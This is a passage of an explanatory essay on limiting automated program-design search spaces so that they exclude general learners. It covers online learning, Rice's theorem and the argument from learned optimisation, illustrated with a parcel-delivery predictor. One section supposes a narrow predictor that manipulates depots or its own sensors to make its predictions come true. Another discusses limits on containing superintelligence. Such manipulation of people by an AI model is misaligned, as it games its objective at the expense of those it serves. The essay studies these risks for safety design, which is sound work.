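# Restricting design search spaces to exclude general learning components

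## Automated design and the proposal to leave learners out

Automated design uses a computer search to find a program that a person would otherwise have to write. The search process, or designer, proposes candidate programs for a task, scores each one and keeps the best. These programs are called solvers, and the set of all solvers the designer can propose is its search space. Some people who work on AI safety worry that a designer with a large search space may return a solver that learns, even for a narrow task, and that a learner can pick up abilities nobody asked for. One proposed remedy is to shrink the search space until it contains no such learners.

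In *GRAFT* (2026), a method for designing systems built around language models, every candidate S is a Python program that takes a task as input and returns an answer. The designer runs each candidate on a fixed set of test cases to get a score J(S), selects and varies candidates to make the next generation, and stops after at most a set number of rounds. It then outputs the program with the highest J in the final population. J measures only how good the answers are, so the designer judges a short fixed calculation and a program that learns while it runs by the same standard, provided both are in the population.

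New candidates can come from random mutation, gradient descent or, increasingly, a language model that edits code. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve uses the last method. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. The system then draws earlier programs from a database and has language models modify them. It compiles and scores the results, and adds only the top-ranked correct programs to the database.

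*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) divides a designer into three parts: the search space, the algorithm that explores it, and the function that evaluates candidates. The designer can find only what the search space can represent. The paper's example is PromptBreeder, which rewrites only the text prompts of an AI agent and so can never return an agent with a different workflow. The paper recommends the other extreme, a space of ordinary code. Most programming languages are Turing complete, meaning they can express any computation, so a code space in theory contains every possible agent and every possible learner.

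Some design spaces are small enough to count. *pTNAS* (2024), on neural networks for tabular data, gives an example space of networks with six hidden layers, each in one of five widths. A search of that space can only return one of its 5⁶ = 15,625 architectures. In *Neural Architecture Search*, a survey of automated neural network design, Elsken, Metzen and Hutter (2018) write that prior knowledge can shrink the space and make the search easier, but that it also introduces a human bias that may exclude designs nobody has thought of yet.

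At least in mathematics, the search space matters quite a lot compared with the sophistication of the search method. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compared an elaborate code-evolving system, ShinkaEvolve, with two plain methods, one of which just asks a language model for many programs and keeps the best. Over nine mathematical problems, one plain method matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and the other on six. On one problem, where lower is better, every method improved the known bound only from 0.3523 to 0.3521. The researchers then restated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482 on the same $20 budget. The restatement also made the problem easier to optimise, so the larger space can't explain all of the improvement, and the expense of the experiments limited ShinkaEvolve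 to one run per problem. Still, the result bears on the proposal to leave learners out, because it shows that whoever defines the space has real control over what the search produces, and that a tighter space may lower the score with all else held equal. None of the nine problems involved a ban on learners, so estimating how much such a ban would lower performance requires other evidence.

### A program to predict parcel deliveries

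Suppose a courier company asks a designer for a program that predicts how many hours a parcel will take to arrive. The program gets ten measurements taken at dispatch, such as distance, weight and hour of the day, and the designer scores candidate programs on a year of past deliveries. Very different programs could do this job.

The designer could return a fixed formula that adds a constant number of hours, 0.05 hours per kilometre, and a term for each of the other nine measurements. The designer would choose the coefficients using the past deliveries, and they would never change afterwards, so the same ten measurements would give the same answer in January and in June.

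It could instead return a formula that corrects itself. This formula starts with the same coefficients, but after each delivery it adds a small correction to each one, equal to a step size times the prediction error times the corresponding measurement. Suppose the program predicts 30 hours for a parcel going 400 kilometres, and the parcel takes 34. With a step size of one millionth, the coefficient for distance rises by 0.000001 × 4 × 400 = 0.0016, from 0.05 to 0.0516. If a bridge closes and every lorry slows down, the self-correcting formula will gradually adjust, unlike the fixed one. Changing stored parameters in this way, using data the solver receives while in use, is called online learning.

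The designer could also return a program that rewrites its own code. The program might start as either kind of formula, then add an eleventh input for the weather, swap the formula for a neural network, or replace the rule it uses to make corrections. An engineer who reads the code on the first day therefore learns little about what will be running on day 100.

If road conditions shifted during the year of test data, the self-correcting formula may well score better than the fixed one, and the designer will keep it for that reason alone. This is not alarming in itself, because a formula with ten adjustable coefficients can only become another weighting of the same ten measurements. The proposal is mainly meant to exclude general learning components, which are roughly parts that improve with experience on many kinds of task, including tasks the solver was not built for.

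A search space built only from elementary operations can still contain learners, as *AutoML-Zero* (2020) shows. The paper presents a designer that evolves whole machine-learning algorithms from simple mathematical operations, which are the primitives of its search space. Each evolved program has a Setup function, a Predict function and a Learn function. In the parcel example, Setup would set the starting coefficients, Predict would compute the hours and Learn would correct the coefficients. The researchers were looking for learning algorithms, so their work isn't evidence that learners emerge when nobody is looking for them.

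### The four restrictions

The proposal is to limit what the designer may build. It has four versions, and a company could adopt several at once.

1. No online learning: the solver's stored parameters stay frozen after approval or release, whatever data it then meets.
2. No open-ended self-modification: the solver may not change its own code, architecture or learning rule.
3. A compute cap: the solver must work within a fixed upper limit on steps, time or memory.
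4. Only verifiable or interpretable programs: the designer may propose a program only if a machine can check a stated property of it before it runs, or if a competent person can follow its working by reading it.

The ban on online learning removes the self-correcting parcel formula, and the ban on self-modification removes the program that rewrites itself. The other two restrictions don't mention learning. A compute cap helps if a general learner needs more steps or memory than the narrow job does. A requirement that programs be checkable or readable helps if the check covers learning, or if a reader would recognise a learner and object to it. Neither restriction necessarily excludes the self-correcting formula, whose correction rule is one line long, takes a few dozen multiplications and additions per parcel, and is easy to read.

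A frozen solver also depends on learning, but all of it happened on the designer's side, before release. The fixed formula has good coefficients because the designer fitted them to a year of deliveries.

### Space, score and inspection

A company that wants no learners could instead leave the search space alone and put a penalty in the score. Hu and colleagues point out that an evaluation function may cover cost, latency or safety as well as performance. Suppose the fixed formula misses by 3.0 hours on average and the self-correcting one by 2.2. With a penalty of half an hour for changing coefficients in use, the self-correcting formula still wins, at 2.7. With a penalty of a full hour it loses, at 3.2. So a penalty excludes learners only up to a certain gain in accuracy, and somebody has to guess in advance how large the gain might be. With a restricted space the size of the gain is irrelevant,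 because the designer can't propose the learner at any score. (A penalty also needs a way to detect learning in a candidate, which for ten coefficients is trivial and for a large neural network is not.)

Another option is to let the designer search freely and then examine the finished solver. *SeaEvo* (2026), a paper on evolving algorithms with language models, recommends safety checks, resource limits, robustness testing and human review before anyone uses an automatically discovered algorithm in production or in a safety-critical setting. Inspecting the solver afterwards doesn't limit or slow the search, but it depends entirely on the examiner recognising a learner. If learners score better and the company reruns the search after every rejection, it may end up with the first learner that the examiner fails to notice.

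Automated designers already work within hard limits, for ordinary engineering reasons. In *RadonBench* (2026), a benchmark of search methods for geometry problems, a language model may edit only four functions of a program. The wrapper around them, the resource accounting, the geometry code and the evaluator stay fixed, and one evaluation allows at most 1,000 calls to a supplied routine. These limits restrict which code may change and how much it may run, but they do not ban learning inside the four functions. Such a ban would need a separate rule.

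Limits of this kind can also exclude good designs. *AlgoEvo* (2026), which describes a system that discovers optimisation algorithms, lists the system's strict sandbox as a limitation because, although it blocks cheating on the score, it may also suppress valid but unconventional solutions that don't fit the prescribed code format. The paper does not report how often this happens.

### Where the idea comes from

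The proposal has no single founding paper. People have discussed it in pieces, usually on the way to something else.

One part of the proposal comes from attempts to confine an AI system to a single domain. *Censoring out-of-domain representations*, a short post that grew out of a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI), starts from the observation that a capable reasoner given a narrow task may find a solution outside that task's domain. It might alter its own sensors or influence human psychology instead of changing what it was supposed to change. A system that predicts parcel arrival times, if it had general reasoning ability and could communicate with the depots, could make its predictions more accurate by persuading the depots to hold early parcels until the predicted hour.

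The post proposes removing out-of-domain knowledge from a network. The network's builders would train extra networks to extract this information from the main network's internal representations, then reverse the training signal so that the main network erases it. To preserve performance on the task, they would erase only knowledge beyond that of a baseline model already known to be safe. The post reports no experiment and ends with a request for a toy example. Commenters objected that the scheme needs a very specific definition of what lies outside the domain, and one of them thought a list of permitted knowledge would be far more reliable than a list of forbidden knowledge. A restricted search space can be a similar list of permitted parts, limiting the designer to certain primitives.

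There is limited present-day evidence for the observation. Emde et al. (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, note that firms build customer-support bots and other narrow services on general language models, and that hostile users can get these models to produce output outside the intended domain. Their method provably bounds this behaviour while leaving the general model in place. However, these bots had general ability from the beginning, so their misbehaviour is not evidence of whether a designer that starts from additions and multiplications would arrive at a general learner.

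The largest piece of work here is Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler pictures advanced AI as a growing collection of services, including one that develops new services. An AI service, as defined on the discussion site LessWrong, delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources, in bounded time. This differs from an agent that pursues open-ended goals indefinitely. When somebody needs a new ability, a separate development process builds and tests a new service, leaving the existing ones unchanged.

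Much of this depends on a distinction between learning and competence. An expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories would still be an expert. Software developers routinely separate the two, since each released version can be fixed. A central developer gathers experience from many copies, then trains, tests and releases an upgrade. The courier company could likewise collect errors from every depot and issue a new frozen formula each month, instead of using one that corrects itself depot by depot. Drexler expects the central arrangement to be safer and also to produce better results, because it pools much more data. That seems plausible for parcels, except that if a bridge closed, the formula would not account for it until the next release, which could be weeks later.

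He also denies that better abilities require self-modification. This connects his model to the strategy in Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* of building powerful AI that uses understood algorithms and does not improve itself.

Drexler expects narrow products mainly because unused machinery consumes resources. He argues that a translation system under strong pressure to be efficient will not contain the machinery to plan a vehicle's route, just as a race car can't carry a busload of passengers. Developers needn't weight resources by their real prices, and can choose whatever weights they like to shape the system. The argument rests on an engineering analogy, without experiments, and holds only where the task is bounded and the score penalises resource use. It concerns how designs are scored, so the general learner remains in the search space, and Drexler expects optimisation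 not to select it.

The same report describes a case in which selecting for small programs favours a general learner. Drexler imagines developers who reward the shortest program that can expand, given data and computing power, into separate systems for translation, robot control, theorem proving, spacecraft design and more. This removes knowledge of geography, history and chemistry, and leaves a small general learning kernel. He offers this as a safety technique, since a kernel with no knowledge of the world has little basis for harmful plans. The case is also a warning for the proposal to exclude learners, because a size penalty removes only what the scored tasks don't need, and with enough different tasks a general learner may be the smallest program that does them all.

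Drexler does not ask anyone to exclude learners from the search space. He observes that automated search in 2019 still needed people to define its search spaces, and he expects this to continue for some time. Gideoni and colleagues found much the same in 2026, so people still mostly decide what an automated designer may propose. Drexler also accepts broad knowledge in a service. His example translator could know a great deal about psychology and physics and remain safe, he argues, because translating a text is a bounded job. The proposal to restrict the search space keeps his frozen releases and separate developer, but it does not assume that a bounded job will produce a bounded solver.

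## What counts as a general learning component

A ban on general learning components needs a definition that people can apply to a particular program. The usual definition of learning is Tom Mitchell's, given in *Chapter 1* of a set of university course notes. A program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance on those tasks, as measured by P, improves with E. In the lecture slides *Intro to Machine Learning*, the example is a program that plays checkers, where P is the percentage of games won and E is the program's practice against itself. For the courier company, T is predicting delivery times, P is the average error in hours and E is the record of completed deliveries. By this definition, the self-correcting formula learns and the fixed formula doesn't. If P were speed, neither formula would learn, because the self-correcting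 formula takes as long on its thousandth parcel as on its first.

A component's generality depends on how many tasks it can learn to do better. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over some scope of tasks, after accounting for what it started with and how much it practised. Enough built-in knowledge or practice can produce high skill at any number of tasks with almost no ability to generalise. A program may therefore be a general learner even if it has no useful skills at first, while a system that translates forty languages but can no longer learn is not.

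A general learning component is one that meets Mitchell's definition on a wide range of tasks, including some the solver was not built for. There is no natural cutoff for "wide," so somebody has to choose one.

### The smallest learner

The correction rule in the self-correcting parcel formula is the least-mean-squares rule, where the rate is the step size:

new weight = old weight + rate × error × input

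The smallest version has a single weight and predicts weight × input. Suppose the weight is 0.5, the input is 2, the true value is 3 and the learning rate is 0.1. The prediction is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so the error is 3 − 1 = 2. Adding rate × error × input to the weight gives 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 × 2 = 0.9, and the next prediction for the same input is 1.8. Each correction multiplies the error by 1 − rate × input², which here is 0.6. The error goes from 2 to 1.2 to 0.72, and after ten corrections it is about 0.012. The weight approaches 1.5, which gives the true value of 3.

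With a rate of 0.6, the multiplier would be −1.4, and the error would go from 2 to −2.8 to 3.92. Only one constant in the code has changed, but performance now gets worse with experience, so by Mitchell's definition the program does not learn this task.

The one-weight program is a narrow learner because experience can only change a single number. If the correct output is 3 for an input of 2 and also 3 for an input of 4, the first case needs a weight of 1.5 and the second needs 0.75, so no single weight fits both. Yet the program can learn about many subjects, such as exchange rates, fuel consumption or delivery times, provided the answer is proportional to the input. Counting subjects therefore overstates its generality, and it is better to count the kinds of relationship a component can represent.

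The correction rule doesn't set that limit. Least mean squares is a simple case of gradient descent, which developers use to make the same sort of correction to billions of weights when they train large language models. Generality depends on both the rule and what it can adjust, so a list of forbidden update rules wouldn't separate narrow learners from general ones.

Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) define this pairing exactly in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a learner as a basis, which is a set of behaviours, and a learning rule, which picks one member of the basis after each new piece of history. For the one-weight program, the basis contains every formula of the form weight × input. They prove that for any agent in any environment, infinitely many bases don't contain the agent but still allow a learning rule to reproduce it.

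Under this definition, even the fixed parcel formula can count as a continual learner, depending on the basis. Suppose the basis is a set of programs that each give one constant answer, such as 30 hours for every parcel. The formula then appears to switch between these programs as different parcels arrive and never settles, so it counts as a continual learner. If the basis is instead the set of all ten-coefficient formulas, it never switches. Abel and colleagues accept this dependence and conjecture that any definition of continual learning will need some arbitrary reference. They point out that the design usually supplies an obvious one, such as all the weight settings of a given neural network. Relative to that reference, developers do produce a non-learner when they train an agent, stop its learning and deploy it, which is the familiar practice that *Position* (2026) argues against. A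 ban would have to specify its reference by stating which stored numbers must not change.

### Search, memory and adaptation

A route planner finds a better route in ten seconds than in one. If it starts from nothing on the next request, it has only searched, because the improvement came from more computing rather than from experience.

In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Learning Programs*, Dietterich distinguishes two kinds of learning by asking whether a program with unlimited time and memory would behave differently after its experience than before it. If so, the program has learned at what he calls the knowledge level. If it has only become faster, he calls the change symbol-level learning.

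*Learning at the Knowledge Level* (Dietterich, 1986) describes existing programs that differ in whether and how their knowledge changed. LEX solved integrals by trying standard operations, and with practice it built up hints about when to use each one. It became much faster, but given enough time it could have solved every solvable integral from the start, so its knowledge never changed. MRS was a database that drew logical conclusions. Given that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, it returned no answer on whether Homer was mortal. Once the user added that Homer was a man, it returned yes. By Dietterich's definition MRS had learned, although he notes that people don't usually think of databases as learners. AQ11 used 290 examples of diseased soybean plants to produce rules for diagnosing 15 diseases. Those rules didn't follow logically from the examples, so AQ11 had made what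 he calls an inductive leap.

The proposal to exclude learners mostly concerns inductive leaps, because they let a solver perform well on cases that nobody gave it. A database that stores facts and derives conclusions from them can still surprise its owner, but only with conclusions already implied by what people entered.

Fixed adaptation is easier to distinguish from learning. A simple thermostat responds to a cold room by turning on the heater, but it does this no better on its thousandth day than on its first.

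### Hard cases

These distinctions blur in ordinary engineering parts, some of which the courier company might well want in its solver.

A **lookup table** that never changes is not a learner, and one that adds new entries is a memory. If the program also returns the answer from the closest stored entry when there is no exact match, it can respond to inputs it has never stored. For example, a table of colour codes and names could name a new shade. With enough entries and a sensible measure of closeness, it can approximate a huge variety of relationships, which makes it far more general than the one-weight learner. A ban should cover it if the table can grow without limit, even though the program consists of little more than storage and subtraction.

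A thermostat with an integral term adds up its past errors and uses the total to set the heat. Suppose it sets the heat to 0.5 × error + 0.1 × the sum of errors, and the house needs 2 units of heat to stay at its target of 20 degrees. Without the sum, the room would have to stay below 20 degrees for the heater to run. With it, the sum settles at 20, which supplies the 2 units with no remaining error. The sum now reflects how quickly the house loses heat, and the thermostat performs better because it has stored this. Mitchell's definition makes the thermostat a learner, but it has one adjustable number and one job, and most engineers would call it a controller. A ban that covered it would rule out a great deal of ordinary industrial control for no benefit.

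A **Kalman filter** is a standard method for estimating something from noisy measurements, such as a lorry's position. It moves its estimate towards each new measurement by a fraction called the gain. If the quantity is constant and the starting uncertainty equals the measurement noise, the gains are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, whatever the measurements are, so this use seems to be fixed adaptation. If an engineer instead makes the unknown quantities the ten coefficients of the parcel formula, the same equations become recursive least squares, a well-known learning algorithm. The two uses differ only in what the numbers stand for, so an inspector who wants to ban one and keep the other can't do it from the equations alone.

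**A cache and a SAT solver.** A cache keeps recent results so that the program doesn't have to compute them again. A SAT solver looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. When it reaches a contradiction, it records a new clause, called a learned clause, that rules out the combination of values that caused it. The clause follows logically from the original formula, so in Dietterich's terms the solver has only become faster. A ban aimed at new abilities can allow both. The argument for including them in the ban is that real programs have deadlines. Given one minute per problem, a program that speeds up will start to solve problems it used to fail, which will look like a new ability to an observer who sees only its answers. A SAT solver's learned clauses only help with one formula, because they needn't hold for any other, whereas LEX's hints carried over from one integral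 to the next.

**A bandit algorithm.** A bandit algorithm repeatedly picks from a list of options, records how each one turns out and gradually favours the best. If three delivery routes have averaged 30, 34 and 28 hours, it will send most parcels by the 28-hour route and occasionally test the others. It is a learner, but it can learn only which option on the list is best, so a ban on general learners could allow it. People might still object to it because it gathers its own data by experimenting on the world. Experiments with delivery routes are harmless enough, but some people would not want the same algorithm choosing among messages to customers.

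A frozen language model, whose weights no longer change, can often continue an invented pattern when its prompt contains several examples. Researchers disagree about whether this is learning. *Learning without training* (2025) describes a dispute over whether the examples teach the model something, help it retrieve abilities it gained in training, or merely serve as evidence for a statistical inference.

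Evidence is mixed on whether in-context learning counts as learning. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, prove that a model trained on a mixture of hidden tasks can, under mild assumptions, learn those tasks efficiently from its prompt. They add that in this setting the model is identifying the task more than learning it. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that randomising the labels on the examples in the prompt made Llama 2 70B's predictions worse on average across a variety of tasks. The model was therefore using the relationship between inputs and labels, although in related tests models gave more weight to information near the end of the prompt. Niu et al. (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, conclude that in-context learning goes beyond memorised training text but falls short of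 an independent symbolic algorithm. de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, argues that it meets the mathematical definition of learning, but finds in large-scale experiments that its ability to generalise to unseen tasks is limited.

A ban should probably cover the frozen language model whichever side is right, since it can do a far wider range of tasks than anything else on this list. But the dispute affects what else the company should do. Thorough testing at release could in principle find all the model's abilities if prompts only retrieve what it learned in training, but not if prompts create new abilities, because those depend on text that nobody has written yet.

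### Rice's theorem

The company cannot avoid these arguments by building a checker that determines whether any given program behaves like a learner. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, shows that no such checker can exist for programs in a Turing-complete language.

The theorem applies to any property of programs that is semantic, meaning that it depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial, meaning that some programs have it and others don't. For any such property, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether the program has it.

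The theorem isn't about learning in particular, but it carries over easily. Treat the history of past deliveries as part of the input and the next prediction as the output. Once E, T and P are fixed, and P depends only on the quality of the predictions, "improves with experience" is a semantic property, and some programs have it while others lack it. (Getting faster is not semantic in this sense, because two programs can give the same answers at different speeds.)

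A checker that always identifies learners correctly can't exist, because it could also tell whether any program stops on a given input, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. For any program A and input I, we can write a wrapper that runs A on I, discards the result, and then behaves exactly like the self-correcting parcel formula. If A stops, the wrapper is a learner. If A runs forever, the wrapper never makes a prediction, so it has nothing to improve and isn't a learner. Knowing whether the wrapper is a learner would therefore reveal whether A stops on I. Replacing the parcel formula with a general learner gives the same result for general learning components.

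Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) use the same construction for harm in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. Their wrapper runs an arbitrary program and then carries out a procedure that harms people, so a perfect detector of harmful programs would also solve the halting problem. They conclude that no algorithm can contain every possible superintelligence. They add that we may not be able to tell when one has arrived, because Rice's theorem also applies to whether a program displays superintelligence.

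Their summary of the theorem is too broad because it covers any non-trivial property of a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) and omits the condition that the property be semantic. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a preprint that is otherwise even more pessimistic about verification, gives a counterexample. Whether a machine's description has at most 100 states is a structural property that anyone can check by counting. Similarly, a checker can establish whether a program contains an instruction that overwrites its coefficients, but it can't always establish whether the program will ever reach that instruction.

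The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from proving things about a particular program. The fixed parcel formula stores nothing between parcels, so past deliveries can't affect its next answer, which proves that it doesn't learn. Alfonseca and colleagues make the same point about Turing's result, noting that people can still predict whether many individual programs will halt. They add that undecidable problems can have solutions at any fixed size, although the method must become more complex without limit as the size grows.

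The proof also needs a language in which the wrapper can run any program. If the designer may use only additions and multiplications of the ten measurements and fixed constants, with no storage between parcels, nobody can write the wrapper. No program in that language is a learner, so a correct checker always returns "no". The case is less simple for languages with a fixed, finite amount of memory. Gumbau Mezquita notes that exhaustive search can settle questions about a fixed finite system, which is part of the appeal of proposals to build only machines that are sure to halt, but in the worst case the search is hopelessly long.

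Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that verification works for restricted classes of programs, such as those used for train scheduling. They reject it for superintelligence, arguing that a machine meant to help with epidemics or climate change would need a Turing-complete language and the state of the world as its input. This objection is much weaker for a parcel predictor, which needs neither.

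A workable ban therefore has to refer to things a checker can establish, such as which operations a program contains, what it can store, or how many steps it may take. None of these is the same as being a general learner, so any such ban will be an approximation. Suppose the company allows its solver to carry at most 100 bytes from one parcel to the next, at 8 bytes per number. The thermostat's running total takes 8 bytes and the ten coefficients of the self-correcting formula take 80, so both are allowed. The Kalman version of the formula also stores a ten-by-ten table of uncertainties, which brings it to 880 bytes, so it fails. A closest-match table holding 10,000 deliveries takes 880,000 bytes and rightly fails, but the limit also rules out a harmless cache of any useful size. A frozen language model that receives a fresh prompt with each parcel carries nothing over, so it passes. The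 company could close that gap by limiting prompt length, but the model then could not read a long document when the job required it.

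## Why a search for a narrow solver might produce a general learner

Any workable ban on learners will also exclude some harmless programs, so there should be a good reason to expect that a designer would otherwise return a general learner. The argument for the ban has five steps:

1. The designer keeps whatever scores best.
2. On varied or changing tasks, a learner scores better than fixed rules of the same size.
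3. Learners lie within reach of the search.
4. A general learner brings risks that a fixed solver does not.
5. Therefore, people should leave learners out of the search space.

Most of the evidence comes from research with other aims, and it supports some steps much better than others.

### 1. The designer keeps whatever scores best

Evolutionary searches often return solutions that surprise the people running them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) collects examples. In one, researchers used simulated evolution to find many ways for a six-legged robot to walk, which they classified by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They thought the robot couldn't walk without any of its feet ever touching the ground, but the search found a gait that did this.

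Many designers don't keep the best program. In *AutoML-Zero*, each cycle of the search deletes the oldest program in the population, however well it scores. The system also terminates any program that takes more than four times as long to run as a plain neural network, so a slow learner could disappear even if its predictions were excellent. But before a high-scoring program is deleted, it usually wins several of the comparisons that decide which program to copy, so its descendants spread. The argument needs only the weaker claim that better-scoring programs leave more copies, among those the designer has enough compute to run.

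Selecting the final program can also favour learners. AutoML-Zero used 36 pairs of image classes for the search, then ranked the finalists on nine other pairs. This is sensible because it catches programs that have memorised the search tasks, but it also rewards programs that can handle new tasks.

### 2. On varied or changing tasks, a learner beats fixed rules of the same size

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) sets out conditions that make training more likely to produce an optimiser, meaning a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or parameters for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. Optimisers and learners overlap, but they aren't the same. A solver that trains its own weights by gradient descent is both, but a route planner that starts afresh on each request only optimises,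 and a running average of delivery times learns but hardly optimises. The theory therefore has to be extended to cover learners. This seems reasonable where the advantage comes from fitting behaviour to each case as it arises, which both can do.

Hubinger and colleagues give tic-tac-toe as an example of a task that needs no optimiser. Simple rules play it perfectly, so a solver that searches has no advantage. Chess, Go and shogi have far too many positions for simple rules to play perfectly, and the best programs for them in 2019 used a hand-written tree search during play. Search helps because it can concentrate on the current position, while fixed rules must work in every position.

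A toy model in the same paper shows how variety could matter. Suppose a task comes in N versions, each requiring completely different behaviour. The designer has P bits of optimisation power, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidates. It can use them to tune fixed rules, in which case the N versions share them. Or it can build a solver that applies x bits of its own to whichever version it meets, which costs the designer f(x) bits. The best choice is the x that maximises

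(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose P is 100 and f(x) is x². With one version, the best x is 0.5, which raises the total only from 100 bits to 100.25. With 20 versions, the best x is 10, which uses the designer's whole budget and gives each version 10 bits, compared with 5 from fixed rules alone.

The model assumes that f doesn't depend much on N, on the grounds that a general optimising procedure looks much the same in any environment. This is doubtful, because searching well takes knowledge of the domain, and a more varied task may require more of it. If f in the example were N × x², the best x would stay at 0.5 however many versions there were, and variety would give the designer no reason to build a stronger optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that many of the model's assumptions are questionable.

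An experiment in AutoML-Zero bears on this more directly. It used neural networks with random weights, called teachers, to label data, then searched for programs that reproduced the labels. With a single teacher, the search found the teacher's exact prediction formula and wrote its weights into the program as constants. With many teachers (for example, 100), each with different weights, no single set of constants worked for all of them, and the search produced code that learned the weights from examples. The programs could contain learning code in both cases, so the difference seems to come from the variety of tasks. This is good evidence for the premise, although the programs were given labelled examples to learn from, which not every narrow job provides.

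The courier company could introduce this much variety without noticing, because it would still describe the job as predicting delivery times. Predicting them for one depot is a single task. If the company wants one program for 100 depots, each with different roads, a fixed formula with ten coefficients has to compromise between depots. Giving each depot its own ten coefficients takes 1,000 numbers. The self-correcting formula is about as short as the ten-coefficient formula and can adapt to each depot, including one that opens next year.

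Pressure for short programs can have a similar effect even without variety. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a solver for one long maze. Listing every turn takes a lot of space, whereas a general path-finding program is short, so a designer that favours short programs may return a solver for all mazes after seeing only one. Drexler describes a similar case, the general learning kernel, which is the small program left when developers reward brevity across many tasks. Pressure to run quickly should have the opposite effect, because it favours solvers for which the designer has done the work in advance. Hubinger and colleagues conjecture that the smallest possible logic circuit for a problem is never an optimiser.

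The range of algorithms that a solver can represent also matters. A table that stores a separate answer for every input can't be an optimiser in their sense. Recurrent networks have much more scope to become optimisers, because they carry information from one step to the next and can learn even with fixed weights. So do other designs with memory, since they can save intermediate results and continue a calculation later.

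The LessWrong post *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) takes the compression argument further. It defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any problem from a fairly broad class and returns a plan for solving it. Such a process can reuse itself on parts of a problem. For example, a route from Los Angeles to Seattle includes a route from Los Angeles to Sacramento, and the same code can find both. Storing one procedure that accepts any goal is more compact than storing a separate procedure for each, so johnswentworth expects training on varied problems to favour the general one.

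One objection is that efficient search relies on shortcuts, and shortcuts are usually specialised. He replies that there are general ways to produce them. For example, someone planning a trip to the shops can ignore every constraint except time, find a free slot in the calendar, and then bring back the other constraints. Checking the calendar first also helps with planning meetings and holidays, because this shortcut depends more on how busy the person is than on what they want to do.

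The point about shortcuts persuaded the commenter Ivan Vendrov to revise his earlier view that gradient descent doesn't select for inner search. He still rejected the compression argument for current machine learning, because training usually favours weights of small magnitude, which isn't the same as favouring short programs. He added that people could shrink a model like GPT-3 only about twofold before its performance dropped sharply, which suggests that it was using most of its parameters. Lucius Bushnaq replied that he had unpublished mathematics hinting that the two kinds of pressure might be roughly equivalent, and Vendrov said this could change his mind. Their disagreement matters less for designers that search over code, because these can favour short programs directly. AutoML-Zero's mutations, for instance, remove instructions twice as often as they add them.

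The main weakness of the premise is the condition "of the same size". Storage is cheap, so a company could keep the 1,000 coefficients. Hubinger and colleagues make the related point that developers of many 2019 models spent far more computing on training them than on running them, which favoured a large collection of fixed rules over a solver that did its own optimisation. The best reply comes from Thane Ruthenis, in another comment on johnswentworth's post. He argues that an agent keeps meeting new situations, for which it could not have memorised answers. For example, a larger table doesn't help the courier company if a bridge closes for the first time.

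*Discovering Adaptable Symbolic Algorithms from Scratch* (Kelly, Park and colleagues, 2023) studied sudden changes of this sort by extending AutoML-Zero to evolve controllers for a simulated four-legged robot whose limbs could break. The evolved controllers changed their own parameters and calculations as they ran, and they avoided falling in a task where two popular neural-network methods failed. Staying upright is a narrow job, so this result is close to what the premise predicts. However, the researchers were looking for adaptable controllers and chose a task that would reward them. The six-legged robot also coped with broken legs, but its researchers had used evolution to prepare many different gaits in simulation beforehand. Preparing for foreseeable changes can therefore replace some of the learning a robot would otherwise have to do in use.

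### 3. Learners lie within reach of the search

A search space may contain excellent learners that the designer never finds, but AutoML-Zero is the clearest demonstration that a search can build them from very simple parts. Its programs apply 65 operations to a small memory, including arithmetic, trigonometry, vector and matrix operations, averages and random numbers. These operations were chosen because students typically learn them by the end of high school. The set deliberately excludes derivatives and all machine-learning concepts.

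Each program has the Setup, Predict and Learn functions described earlier. For each task, the system runs Setup once. It then goes through the training examples one at a time, running Predict on the inputs and then Learn with the correct answer available. Finally, it runs only Predict on new examples and measures the error. A program's overall score is its median result across the tasks.

The search begins with a population of empty programs. In each cycle it typically picks ten programs at random, copies the best of them and usually mutates the copy. A mutation can insert or remove an instruction, replace all the instructions in one function, or change one argument, such as a constant or a memory address. The system searched 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second on each processor core by using small tasks and recognising programs it had already tested in another form.

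It needed this speed because good programs are rare. Even on simple linear regression, with the search space limited to the necessary operations, random search found only one acceptable program in ten million. Evolution was five times as efficient on that task, and its advantage grew as the tasks became harder. Random search found no solutions for nonlinear data.

The experiment with many teachers produced a two-layer neural network trained by gradient descent. Its Learn function contained backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to change each weight to reduce the error, although the search had no operation that computed derivatives. The researchers helped this search considerably by allowing only operations that appear in such a network and by fixing the number of instructions in each function to match a known solution.

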